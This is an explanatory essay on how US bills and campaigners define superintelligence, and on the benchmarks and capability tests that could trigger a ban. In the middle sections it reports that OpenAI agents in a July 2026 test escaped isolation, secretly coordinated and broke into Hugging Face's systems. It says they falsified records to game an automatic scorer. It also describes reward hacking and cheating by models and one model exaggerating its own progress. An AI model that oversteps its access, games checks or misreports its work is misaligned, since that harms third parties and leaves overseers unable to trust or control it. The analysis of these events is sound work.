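For a model that cost $500 million to train, 1% is $5 million. The company that made the model could easily spend that, but most of its customers could not. Customers who can reach the model only through a website also cannot retrain it, while anyone who downloads a model with published weights (the numbers it learned in training) can. A usable test would have to specify a budget, a time limit and a level of access.

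American gun law has similar wording. The National Firearms Act covers a weapon that can be "readily" restored to automatic fire, and in 1973 a federal appeals court applied it to a gun that needed about eight hours' work in a properly equipped machine shop. Judges can clarify such a word over time. But a gunsmith can inspect a gun and estimate the work required, whereas the easiest way to improve a model may not have been invented yet. A model could be legal at release and illegal a year later because someone published a better way to prompt it.

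### Tools and other agents

Hawley and Blumenthal define each characteristic by what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do. This suggests that an assessor should judge a model together with the product around it, including any search engine, calculator or other programs it can use. Sanders and Casar refer only to an AI "system", which could mean the model or everything connected to it.

According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They coordinated with one another and tried to hide it. An assessor who tested one of those agents alone might find it less capable than a skilled human hacker, but a thousand of them sharing discoveries might match or surpass one. The law would have to settle whether copies that work together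 count as one system, and whether the answer changes when a customer, instead of the developer, decides to run a thousand at once.

The definition also needs to specify what tools and how much time the human has. A model with a calculator will beat a person without one at long division, but that advantage comes from the calculator. It is fair to compare a model without tools to an unaided person, or a model with tools to a person with a computer, a library and colleagues, though the two comparisons will often give different results. The result also depends on the time allowed, since a person can do things in a month that she cannot do in an hour, while a model may produce its best answer in minutes.

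### Which human?

None of the American definitions specifies which humans an AI system has to match or beat. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of a median adult, a typical professional in each field, the best person in each field, or everybody working together.

The choice of human comparator could move the date a ban takes effect by decades. The chess program Mac Hack beat an amateur in a tournament in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. A law that forbade chess programs from exceeding "human performance" might have taken effect at either date. AI has recently moved from amateur to expert level much faster in many subjects, so the delay may now be short. A company that faces prosecution still needs to know which comparator applies.

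Comparing AI with all humans together sets a higher bar than comparing it with the best individual on some tasks, but not on others. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. But a company of several thousand people can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. If the comparator is a large organisation, a system could be better than any individual at everything and still be legal.

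*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, shows how a drafter could be more exact by grading systems by percentile. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The paper reserves the term artificial superintelligence for a system that is superhuman across a wide range of tasks. The comparison group is adults with the relevant skill, so an assessor would compare a model's English prose only with that of fluent writers.

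Patent law already uses a comparator of this kind. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of "ordinary skill" in the field, and courts infer what that person would know from the education and experience of people who work in the field. A court could define an ordinary translator or an ordinary tax lawyer in the same way, but it would find it much harder to define an ordinary human to serve as the standard for most domains at once.

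### How many domains are "most"?

"Most" usually means more than half, but the number required depends on how the domains are listed. The US Department of Labor's occupational database lists 21 cognitive abilities, so "most" would mean at least 11. The same database describes more than 900 occupations, so "most" of those would mean more than 450. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics adds two domains in which computers do well. The phrase "domains or tasks" in Sanders and Casar's summary makes the problem worse, because nobody can list every task.

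The most detailed attempt to list the relevant abilities is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. The paper defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of human test results. The list has ten areas, each weighted at 10%.

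| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

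A legislature could not just adopt the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storing memories, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. Counting areas gives a different result from adding up points. GPT-5 scored more than half marks in five of the ten areas, including full marks in two. "Most" would require six, so GPT-5 was one area short if more than half marks is enough and four short if full marks are required.

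A more basic defect for a ban on superintelligence is that the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A system that equals such a person in every area scores 100%, and so does one that is far better. The scale can help show whether a system matches humans, but the test in the Sanders and Casar bill seems to be whether it exceeds them.

Two older objections also apply. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) that tests designed for people rest on assumptions about people. Someone who passes a bar exam can probably also hold a sensible conversation about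 a client's problem, but a model that passes it may not be able to. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce both problems by testing many separate abilities, including storing new information, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Their approach cannot remove either problem, because each ability still needs its own test.

The zero matters especially for the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, which lists "learning" among the things a superintelligence must do as well as humans. A company could deliberately leave out long-term learning and argue that its model was not superintelligent, whatever else it could do. An official would reply that somebody could easily add it, and the two sides would again be arguing about what "easily" means.

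### The definitions applied to Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a useful test case because the company's president has suggested that it might be AGI. In the verdicts below, GPT-5's scores from a year earlier serve as a minimum for Astra, on the assumption that the newer flagship is at least as capable as the old one.

| Element | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal: long autonomous operation towards broad objectives | Undecidable | OpenAI's agents acted without permission in July, but to complete one narrow assignment, and the bill does not define a "long" stretch |
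| Hawley–Blumenthal: matches or exceeds humans in most domains | Undecidable | GPT-5 fell just short on the generous count, and Astra's result depends on the list and the human |
| Hawley–Blumenthal: potential to modify itself and escape control | Undecidable | Breaking out of a test environment is not self-modification, though "potentially" and "plausibly" set a low bar |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September: matches or exceeds humans in a broad range | Met, if the human is a well-educated adult and a few large fields are enough | GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nearly full marks in general knowledge |
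| Sanders–Casar, 23 September: exceeds humans in most domains | Undecidable | The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues does not measure performance above the human level |
| Sanders–Casar: can disempower humanity | Unmet | Nobody has shown that it can |
| Sanders–Casar precursor: can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Met, on the sponsors' own account of today's models | Their September release states that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" |
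| ControlAI's draft: can defeat or get round the institutions that protect the state | Unmet | Nobody has shown that it can |
| Future of Life Institute: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Unmet | Even OpenAI's president went no further than AGI |

On this evidence, the Sanders–Casar definition would probably have made Astra a superintelligence before the wording changed in September. The later wording leaves the question open. If OpenAI's president was using his company's own definition of AGI, his remark would help a prosecutor, because a system that outperforms people at most valuable work is close to one that exceeds them in most domains. A defence lawyer would argue that the remark was marketing.

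In a criminal trial, an undecidable element usually means an acquittal, whereas under prior approval the same doubt could count against the company.

The precursor clause would probably make the comparison with humans unnecessary in Astra's case. Reason argues that current models, as the sponsors describe them, would be illegal whether or not they count as superintelligent. It also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The estimate concerns a different developer, and doubling the pace might not amount to "greatly" accelerating research, though the bill's other verb, "automate", has no such qualifier. If Reason is right, the permanent ban would apply mostly through its list of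 precursors, and the definition of superintelligence would matter mainly for systems that the list missed.

### Values in the definition of intelligence

Some scholars doubt that better measurement would settle what these definitions mean. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions of AGI and finds that they rest on incompatible values, which are often presented as technical choices. OpenAI's definition counts "economically valuable work", so it gives no weight to looking after one's own children. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed the same weight as mathematics. Aguirre includes autonomy because he is worried about control, but an economist interested in wages might leave it out.

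Intelligence tests have long involved such choices. When the psychologists Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford–Binet test in 1937, they discarded some questions on which boys and girls scored very differently, because they thought those questions unfair. The average scores of boys and girls on the finished test therefore depended partly on what its designers considered fair.

Even a purely mathematical definition does not escape the problem. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

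Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, V is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in it, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more. The formula makes no reference to people, schools or jobs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unsuitable choice of language can make almost any agent look brilliant or stupid. Nobody can calculate K exactly in any case.

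A legal definition of superintelligence can depend on a value judgment without being arbitrary. Governments draw poverty lines based on a view of what a decent life requires, and officials then apply them consistently to millions of households. If the list of domains in which AI is compared with humans expresses a judgment about what matters, a legislature has a better claim to write it than a laboratory or a committee of test designers. The legislature first needs to decide what the ban is for.

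A legislature worried about unemployment would list the tasks people do for pay and compare AI with a typical worker. A legislature worried about losing control of AI would care much more about strategy, persuasion, programming and deception, and would compare AI with the best specialists a government could assign to stop it. A system that was bad at bookkeeping could fail the first test for that reason but pass the second.

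## Wording that names the danger

A legislature that fears losing control of AI can ban systems by the danger they pose, without comparing them to people. The second part of Sanders and Casar's definition does this by covering systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", and it gives overthrowing or "undermining" the American government as examples. Campaigners use similar language. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, described superintelligence in California Insider as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself.

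Wording that names the danger makes it clear to the public why anyone would want a ban. It should also remain useful as the technology changes, because it would cover any system of a new design that could overthrow a government. But someone has to prove that a system is dangerous before it does the damage.

### A lawyer's objection

In September 2025, Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer, posted *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI. She kept seeing proposals for an international ban that defined AGI as something like whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She wants a ban to succeed, and thinks this definition would make the ban useless.

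She starts from the premise that the law has to act before the harm, which nobody disputes in the case of extinction. She adds that a prosecutor can prove an outcome only after it has happened, so a ban defined by extinction would take effect when nobody was left to enforce it. Fuzzy definitions are workable in ordinary law because society survives the mistakes. If a court wrongly treats a murder as manslaughter, the result is tragic, but the courts continue to function.

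Her remaining premise is that a ban would follow the European Union's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them build such systems internally and punishes violations mainly with fines. (She also writes that the Act's bans apply only once harm is measurable, which is too strong, since the Act forbids building face databases by indiscriminate scraping whether or not anyone can show harm.) She thinks companies facing only fines would go as far as the law allowed, as multinationals do when they avoid tax legally. She guesses that multinationals get away with about 80% of what tax law was meant to prevent, and thinks the world could not tolerate that much avoidance of an AI ban.

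A company could treat the minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a business expense. The minimum is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If a company expected a model to bring in $10 billion a year, that fine would take less than 4% of the revenue, although a court could set it higher.

Hernandez would instead impose *strict liability*, meaning liability without proof of intent or carelessness, on anyone who builds a system with specified dangerous features. She cites three precedents. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data. American export law penalises supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. European manufacturers must pay for defective products even if they took every care. The last example does not support her proposal, because a customer can claim only after the product has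 caused damage.

She also wants penalties that frighten companies, but American courts are reluctant to combine severe criminal penalties with strict liability. Even in export law, prosecutors who seek a prison sentence have to prove that the exporter acted wilfully. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant faced up to 10 years in prison for owning a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically. The Supreme Court required the government to prove that he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. If courts read an AI ban the same way, a developer who had never tested a model for dangerous abilities could plead ignorance.

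### Causing a catastrophe and being able to cause one

The objection defeats a law against AI that *causes* extinction, but it is much weaker against a law that forbids AI that *can* disempower humanity, because a system has that capability before anyone uses it. Even the wording Hernandez criticises includes "could lead to", so in principle it could apply before extinction occurs.

It remains hard to prove that an AI system could disempower humanity, because nobody can test this directly. People know that wine glasses are fragile because they have broken others, and an engineer can show that a missile could reach a city by firing it the same distance over the ocean. But an AI system's success would depend on how governments, companies and the public fought back, which assessors cannot rehearse. They would have to extrapolate from smaller abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and could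 reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

The phrase "plan and execute" is also hard to apply. A chatbot can already write a plan for a coup, but whether it could carry out the plan depends on money, network access and the number of copies running. The same model might be able to do it in a large data centre but not on a laptop. A developer could also train one model to plan and another to carry out instructions, and argue that neither did both.

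The word "undermining" has the opposite defect of being too broad. A program that wrote convincing false news about an election might undermine a government without disempowering humanity. A court would probably interpret the word narrowly, because the summary gives undermining as an example of disempowering humanity, but a company that sells writing software might not want to rely on that.

European law already uses danger-based wording to regulate AI before harm occurs. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines partly by the models' "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and society. Hernandez herself calls this definition workable. But it triggers duties such as testing and reporting, so a mistaken classification costs a company far less than a mistaken ban would.

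Her worry about fines applies to any definition, and the American bill largely addresses it. MeriTalk explains that the bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, and individuals could go to prison. A company can't budget for its own dissolution as it might for a fine. But a judge may hesitate to dissolve a company if the case rests on a disputed forecast of what its model could do.

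### Replies from the forum

One commenter doubted that many people propose what Hernandez attacked, saying that most proposals they had heard of would limit chips or training compute. The commenter cited the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes limiting how many advanced chips anyone may own. Hernandez conceded that her claim was "probably too broad" and said she had meant campaigners' language.

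A year later, two bills use danger-based wording, although both describe a capability instead of an outcome. ControlAI had help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. That partly answers Hernandez's complaint that campaigners leave lawyers out.

Another commenter argued that a slogan does not have to work as a statute. Americans talked about an "assault weapons ban" in 1994, but the law listed particular guns and features. Hernandez agreed that campaigns can be vague, as long as campaigners have an answer when a legislator asks what exactly they want to forbid. A third participant thought the gun law had failed because many of the features it listed, such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks, were cosmetic. Manufacturers went on selling very similar rifles without them. A precise law can therefore also fail to cover the danger it was written for.

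Others argued for starting with a line that is too broad and narrowing it as knowledge improves. They thought waiting for an accurate definition would bring the danger closer and give the industry time to build up its lobby. One participant proposed treating every system as AGI unless it was a "Verifiably Incapable System", such as a model trained only on the structures of proteins. A critic replied that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon would include a glass of tap water. The proposer answered that physicists can work out how much material a nuclear explosion needs, but nobody knows the equivalent for AGI.

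That answer is a good reason to start with a broad line, but it does not explain how officials would later narrow it. They would need evidence that some of the banned systems are safe, but the ban might prevent the experiments that could produce it, as Ball argued about the Future of Life Institute's statement.

A broad line could also prohibit more than its supporters expect. Hernandez reposted her essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, on Substack, where a reader proposed banning, among other things, any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The reader admitted that the proposed limits might be too strict or too loose. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, so this limit would have outlawed a product already on sale for more than two years.

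A lawyer in Tokyo disputed that companies will always go as close to a legal limit as they can. The lawyer wrote that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some limits ambiguous and penalises companies that follow the text of the law but defeat its purpose. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer acknowledged that such discretion could lead to corruption and instability, but thought that the authority's professionalism prevented this. Hernandez feared that multinationals would respond by moving their most dangerous projects abroad. The Japanese approach would also be harder to apply to AI, because tax officials judge past transactions, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge what a system might do.

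### Attempt, conspiracy and endangerment

Criminal law often defines a crime by its outcome and still punishes people before the outcome occurs. For example, murder requires a death, but a person can be convicted of attempted murder without one. English law punishes an attempt once someone has done something "more than merely preparatory", and many American states require a "substantial step". Conspiracy applies earlier, when people agree to commit a crime, although American federal law often requires one of them to have acted on the agreement.

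A prosecutor does not always have to show that an attempt could have succeeded. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who believed he was handling illegal drugs, although the powder was harmless vegetable matter. By the same reasoning, a company that tried to build an AI capable of overthrowing governments could be guilty even if its design could never have worked. The penalties in the Sanders–Casar summary also apply to attempts.

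Attempt and conspiracy depend on intent, and AI companies do not intend to disempower anyone. A company's stated ambition to build superintelligence may be enough to prove intent if the law defines superintelligence by comparison with people. If the law instead defines it by the danger it poses, the company will reply that it was trying to build a system that people could control, and prosecutors will have to show that it wanted one able to overpower people.

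Reckless endangerment is a closer match. Many American states punish a person who knowingly ignores a substantial risk of killing or seriously injuring someone else, even if nobody gets hurt. ControlAI's offence of reckless disregard is similar. Prosecutors could quote AI executives, who have repeatedly warned of extinction, as Sobel points out. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the risk existed. Jurors already know that firing a gun into a crowded room is dangerous, but if they heard experts disagree about AI as widely as Tegmark and Ball do, they could reasonably acquit.

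Legislatures often avoid this argument by forbidding something specific, such as driving over an alcohol limit. Hernandez wants AI law to work the same way, but lawmakers have no record of superintelligence accidents on which to base a limit.

### Seven conditions and the Hugging Face break-in

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate, describes danger by what a system does instead of what it could do. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven conditions, any one of which is enough. Meeting a condition would not make a system illegal. Officials would test how likely such incidents were, and a developer's duty to take part would depend on whether it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its model. But someone drafting a danger-based ban might well borrow the list.

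In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into software through a specified weakness. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

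Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the most detailed outside account. Two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took control of parts of its systems and obtained private data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

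OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents. On both accounts, the agents went far beyond their task.

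The table applies the seven conditions to the break-in and to much simpler systems.

| Condition in S. 2938 | July 2026 | A simpler system that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | Met: agents had to use one specified weakness and looked for other ways to pass | A chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 |
| Deviates from rules set by people | Met: agents got round the controls that kept them off the internet | An airline chatbot that misstates the refund policy |
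| Changes operating rules or safety constraints without permission | Met: agents gained administrator rights and created accounts on an OpenAI service | A coding assistant that rewrites a test its program has failed |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | Met: OpenAI acknowledges this | A robot vacuum cleaner that leaves through an open front door |
| Pursues goals that people did not intend | Probably met: agents sought a passing score instead of a real solution | A 2016 program that circled to collect points instead of finishing a boat race |
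| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Arguable: agents falsified some records to deceive the scorer | A simulated robot hand from 2017 that fooled human judges by seeming to grasp a ball |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably and harms humanity | Unmet: the harm fell on a few companies | None |

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's chatbot had given him the wrong rules for a bereavement fare. Under a literal reading of the second condition, this error means Air Canada had lost control of an AI system.

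Lawyers could argue at length about the sixth condition. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, mostly in small trials of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and saw little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people. The bill defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving "human designers or operators", but its condition about oversight does not mention humans, which suggests that automatic oversight counts too. An unsuccessful attempt would be enough to qualify as an "adverse AI incident" under the bill.

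A defence lawyer would point out that "otherwise" in the last condition could imply that the first six conditions also require harm to humanity. If a court agreed, the list would cover almost nothing that has happened so far. It would no longer cover Air Canada's chatbot, which made a mistake about a plane ticket, but it would also exclude the break-in, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

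### Weak systems that misbehave and strong ones that obey

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which nobody calls a superintelligence, took part in the attack. OpenAI also reports that *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, occurs in all current frontier language models. A ban triggered by any one of the seven conditions would therefore forbid every leading chatbot.

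The first six conditions do not mention power. The program that went round in circles ignored its designers' goal but did no damage. Superintelligence frightens people because they might be unable to correct such a failure. In July people were able to correct one. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the research model later that month. People had also missed chances to act sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test exchanging messages through an internal service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The list does not distinguish between a system that people failed to control and one that nobody could control.

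This wording would also miss some of the most dangerous systems. If a general ordered a superintelligence to overthrow an elected government and it obeyed, it would be following its operator's instructions within the scope he intended, so it would meet none of the first six conditions. If a system behaved well until it was strong enough to win, an inspector would have nothing to observe until then, and Hernandez's objection would apply in full.

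A system's behavior also depends on the safeguards around it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If a ban applied to the complete product, a developer could comply by adding safeguards that its staff could later switch off. Testing the model alone would leave out precautions that seem to work.

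Finally, a ban triggered by misconduct would discourage companies from looking for it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about deterring AI companies from inviting outside investigators affected how they drafted and edited their report. They worried that bad publicity would deter companies, and a company that risked dissolution would have far more reason to keep investigators out.

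Less drastic consequences would reduce that incentive. Sanders and Casar write in their summary that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and that only superintelligence itself would be destroyed. MeriTalk interprets the bill more strictly, reporting that it would prohibit systems with such capabilities.

To make the ban itself still depend on danger, a drafter would have to add power to the definition. The law could forbid any system that could keep running while its developer and a national government both tried to shut it down. This definition would exclude Air Canada's chatbot and, judging by the events of July, OpenAI's agents. It would cover the general's superintelligence even if that system had never disobeyed anyone. But officials would need a way to find out that a system could resist a government before it tried.

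## Capability tests as the trigger

Testers can check whether an AI system has the smaller abilities it would first need to resist a government, known as *precursor capabilities*, without letting it try to resist one. They would use *capability evaluations*, which test what a system can do under stated conditions. A ban could then apply to any system that showed these capabilities, whether or not people agreed to call it superintelligent. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez suggests that a law could target autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources or systematic deception, though she offers these only as illustrations.

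### How a test becomes a prohibition

The drafter first chooses which ability will trigger the ban. A system would be hard to switch off if it could defeat a shutdown command or replicate autonomously, which means copying itself to new computers and keeping the copies running without help. Automated AI research could let a system build a more capable successor.

Testers then build tasks. To test for replication, they might give a model a rented server and a small budget, and tell it to install a working copy of itself on a second machine. Because they tell the model to try, the test can detect a dangerous ability even in a system that has never disobeyed instructions.

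The tasks need a pass mark. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, its pass mark for autonomous replication was completing at least half of a set of tasks, each in at least one attempt in ten. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper, objects that this mark is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. Chance also affects the result. A model with a true success rate of one in ten on a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a tester who stopped after ten could easily miss the ability.

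The law also has to specify the test conditions, such as which version of the model testers receive, what tools it can use and how long it has. Finally, the law has to say what happens when a model reaches the threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate requires developers to take part in its testing programme before releasing a model, but it sets no score that would block release, so a developer could still release a model that did alarmingly well on every test. A ban would need a clause ordering the developer to stop training the model, or to delete it, once it reached such a score.

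### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. The company applied this threshold on 1 September 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

Either of two conditions is enough to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for all Research Scientists and Research Engineers at Anthropic", at up to five times a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. In practice, the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

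Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. Staff who had used the model in their daily work did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had completed and repeated actions that were not working. The company also saw no sustained doubling, but warned that its indicators lag behind events.

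The doubling condition has already needed redrafting. A version from February 2026 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model later estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the threshold referred to productivity and those estimates were even roughly right, Anthropic would be far past it.

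Outsiders have disputed the company's finding even with the clearer wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a separate 11-week investigation, METR used a combined index of benchmarks since October 2025 to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

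The legal threshold of 2 would fall inside that interval. It counts only the acceleration that AI caused, which METR thinks was more than half. Depending on whether AI caused just over half of the extra 0.9 or all of it, AI raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate. At the top of the interval, the range is 1.9 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

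A ban could not simply copy this threshold. The first condition depends partly on price. A model that could do every researcher's job, but at ten times the competitive cost, would be legal until computing became cheap enough, and would then become illegal even though the model had not changed. The second condition describes the progress of a whole company, so a court that found the condition had been met would not know which model to prohibit.

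Anthropic (2023) promised "a concrete framework" in the first version of its policy. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic has therefore moved from counting completed tasks towards expert judgment, which brings its threshold closer to a general principle.

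### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A model can get very different scores on the same test depending on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% under one setup and 99.9% under another. If a law had banned models that score 80% or higher, Astra's legality would have depended on which setup was used.

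ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The score depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system that finds the solution by trial and error after hundreds of moves gets less credit. For this reason the average human score is well below 100%, and OpenAI estimates it at 48% on the public games.

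The two setups use different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

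ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort without them. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

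Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the developer's own harness shows what a model can do with the tools built for it. The higher score is more relevant to a ban, which is meant to address what a system could do in the world. But the developer's harness may not be the best one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30.2% to clearing every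 level. A law would have to specify who must search for the best harness and how thorough the search must be.

Smaller changes can also move a model across a threshold. Anthropic recently updated the software for a test of virology knowledge, and Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a ban with a threshold of 0.57 would have applied only to Opus 5 under the old software and only to Mythos 5 under the new.

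Even if a system got a perfect score, a court would still have to decide what the score proved. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Scoring rules can matter as much as the setup. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

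METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a time horizon is not the length of time a model can run without stopping. It is the human working time of the tasks that the model completes half the time.

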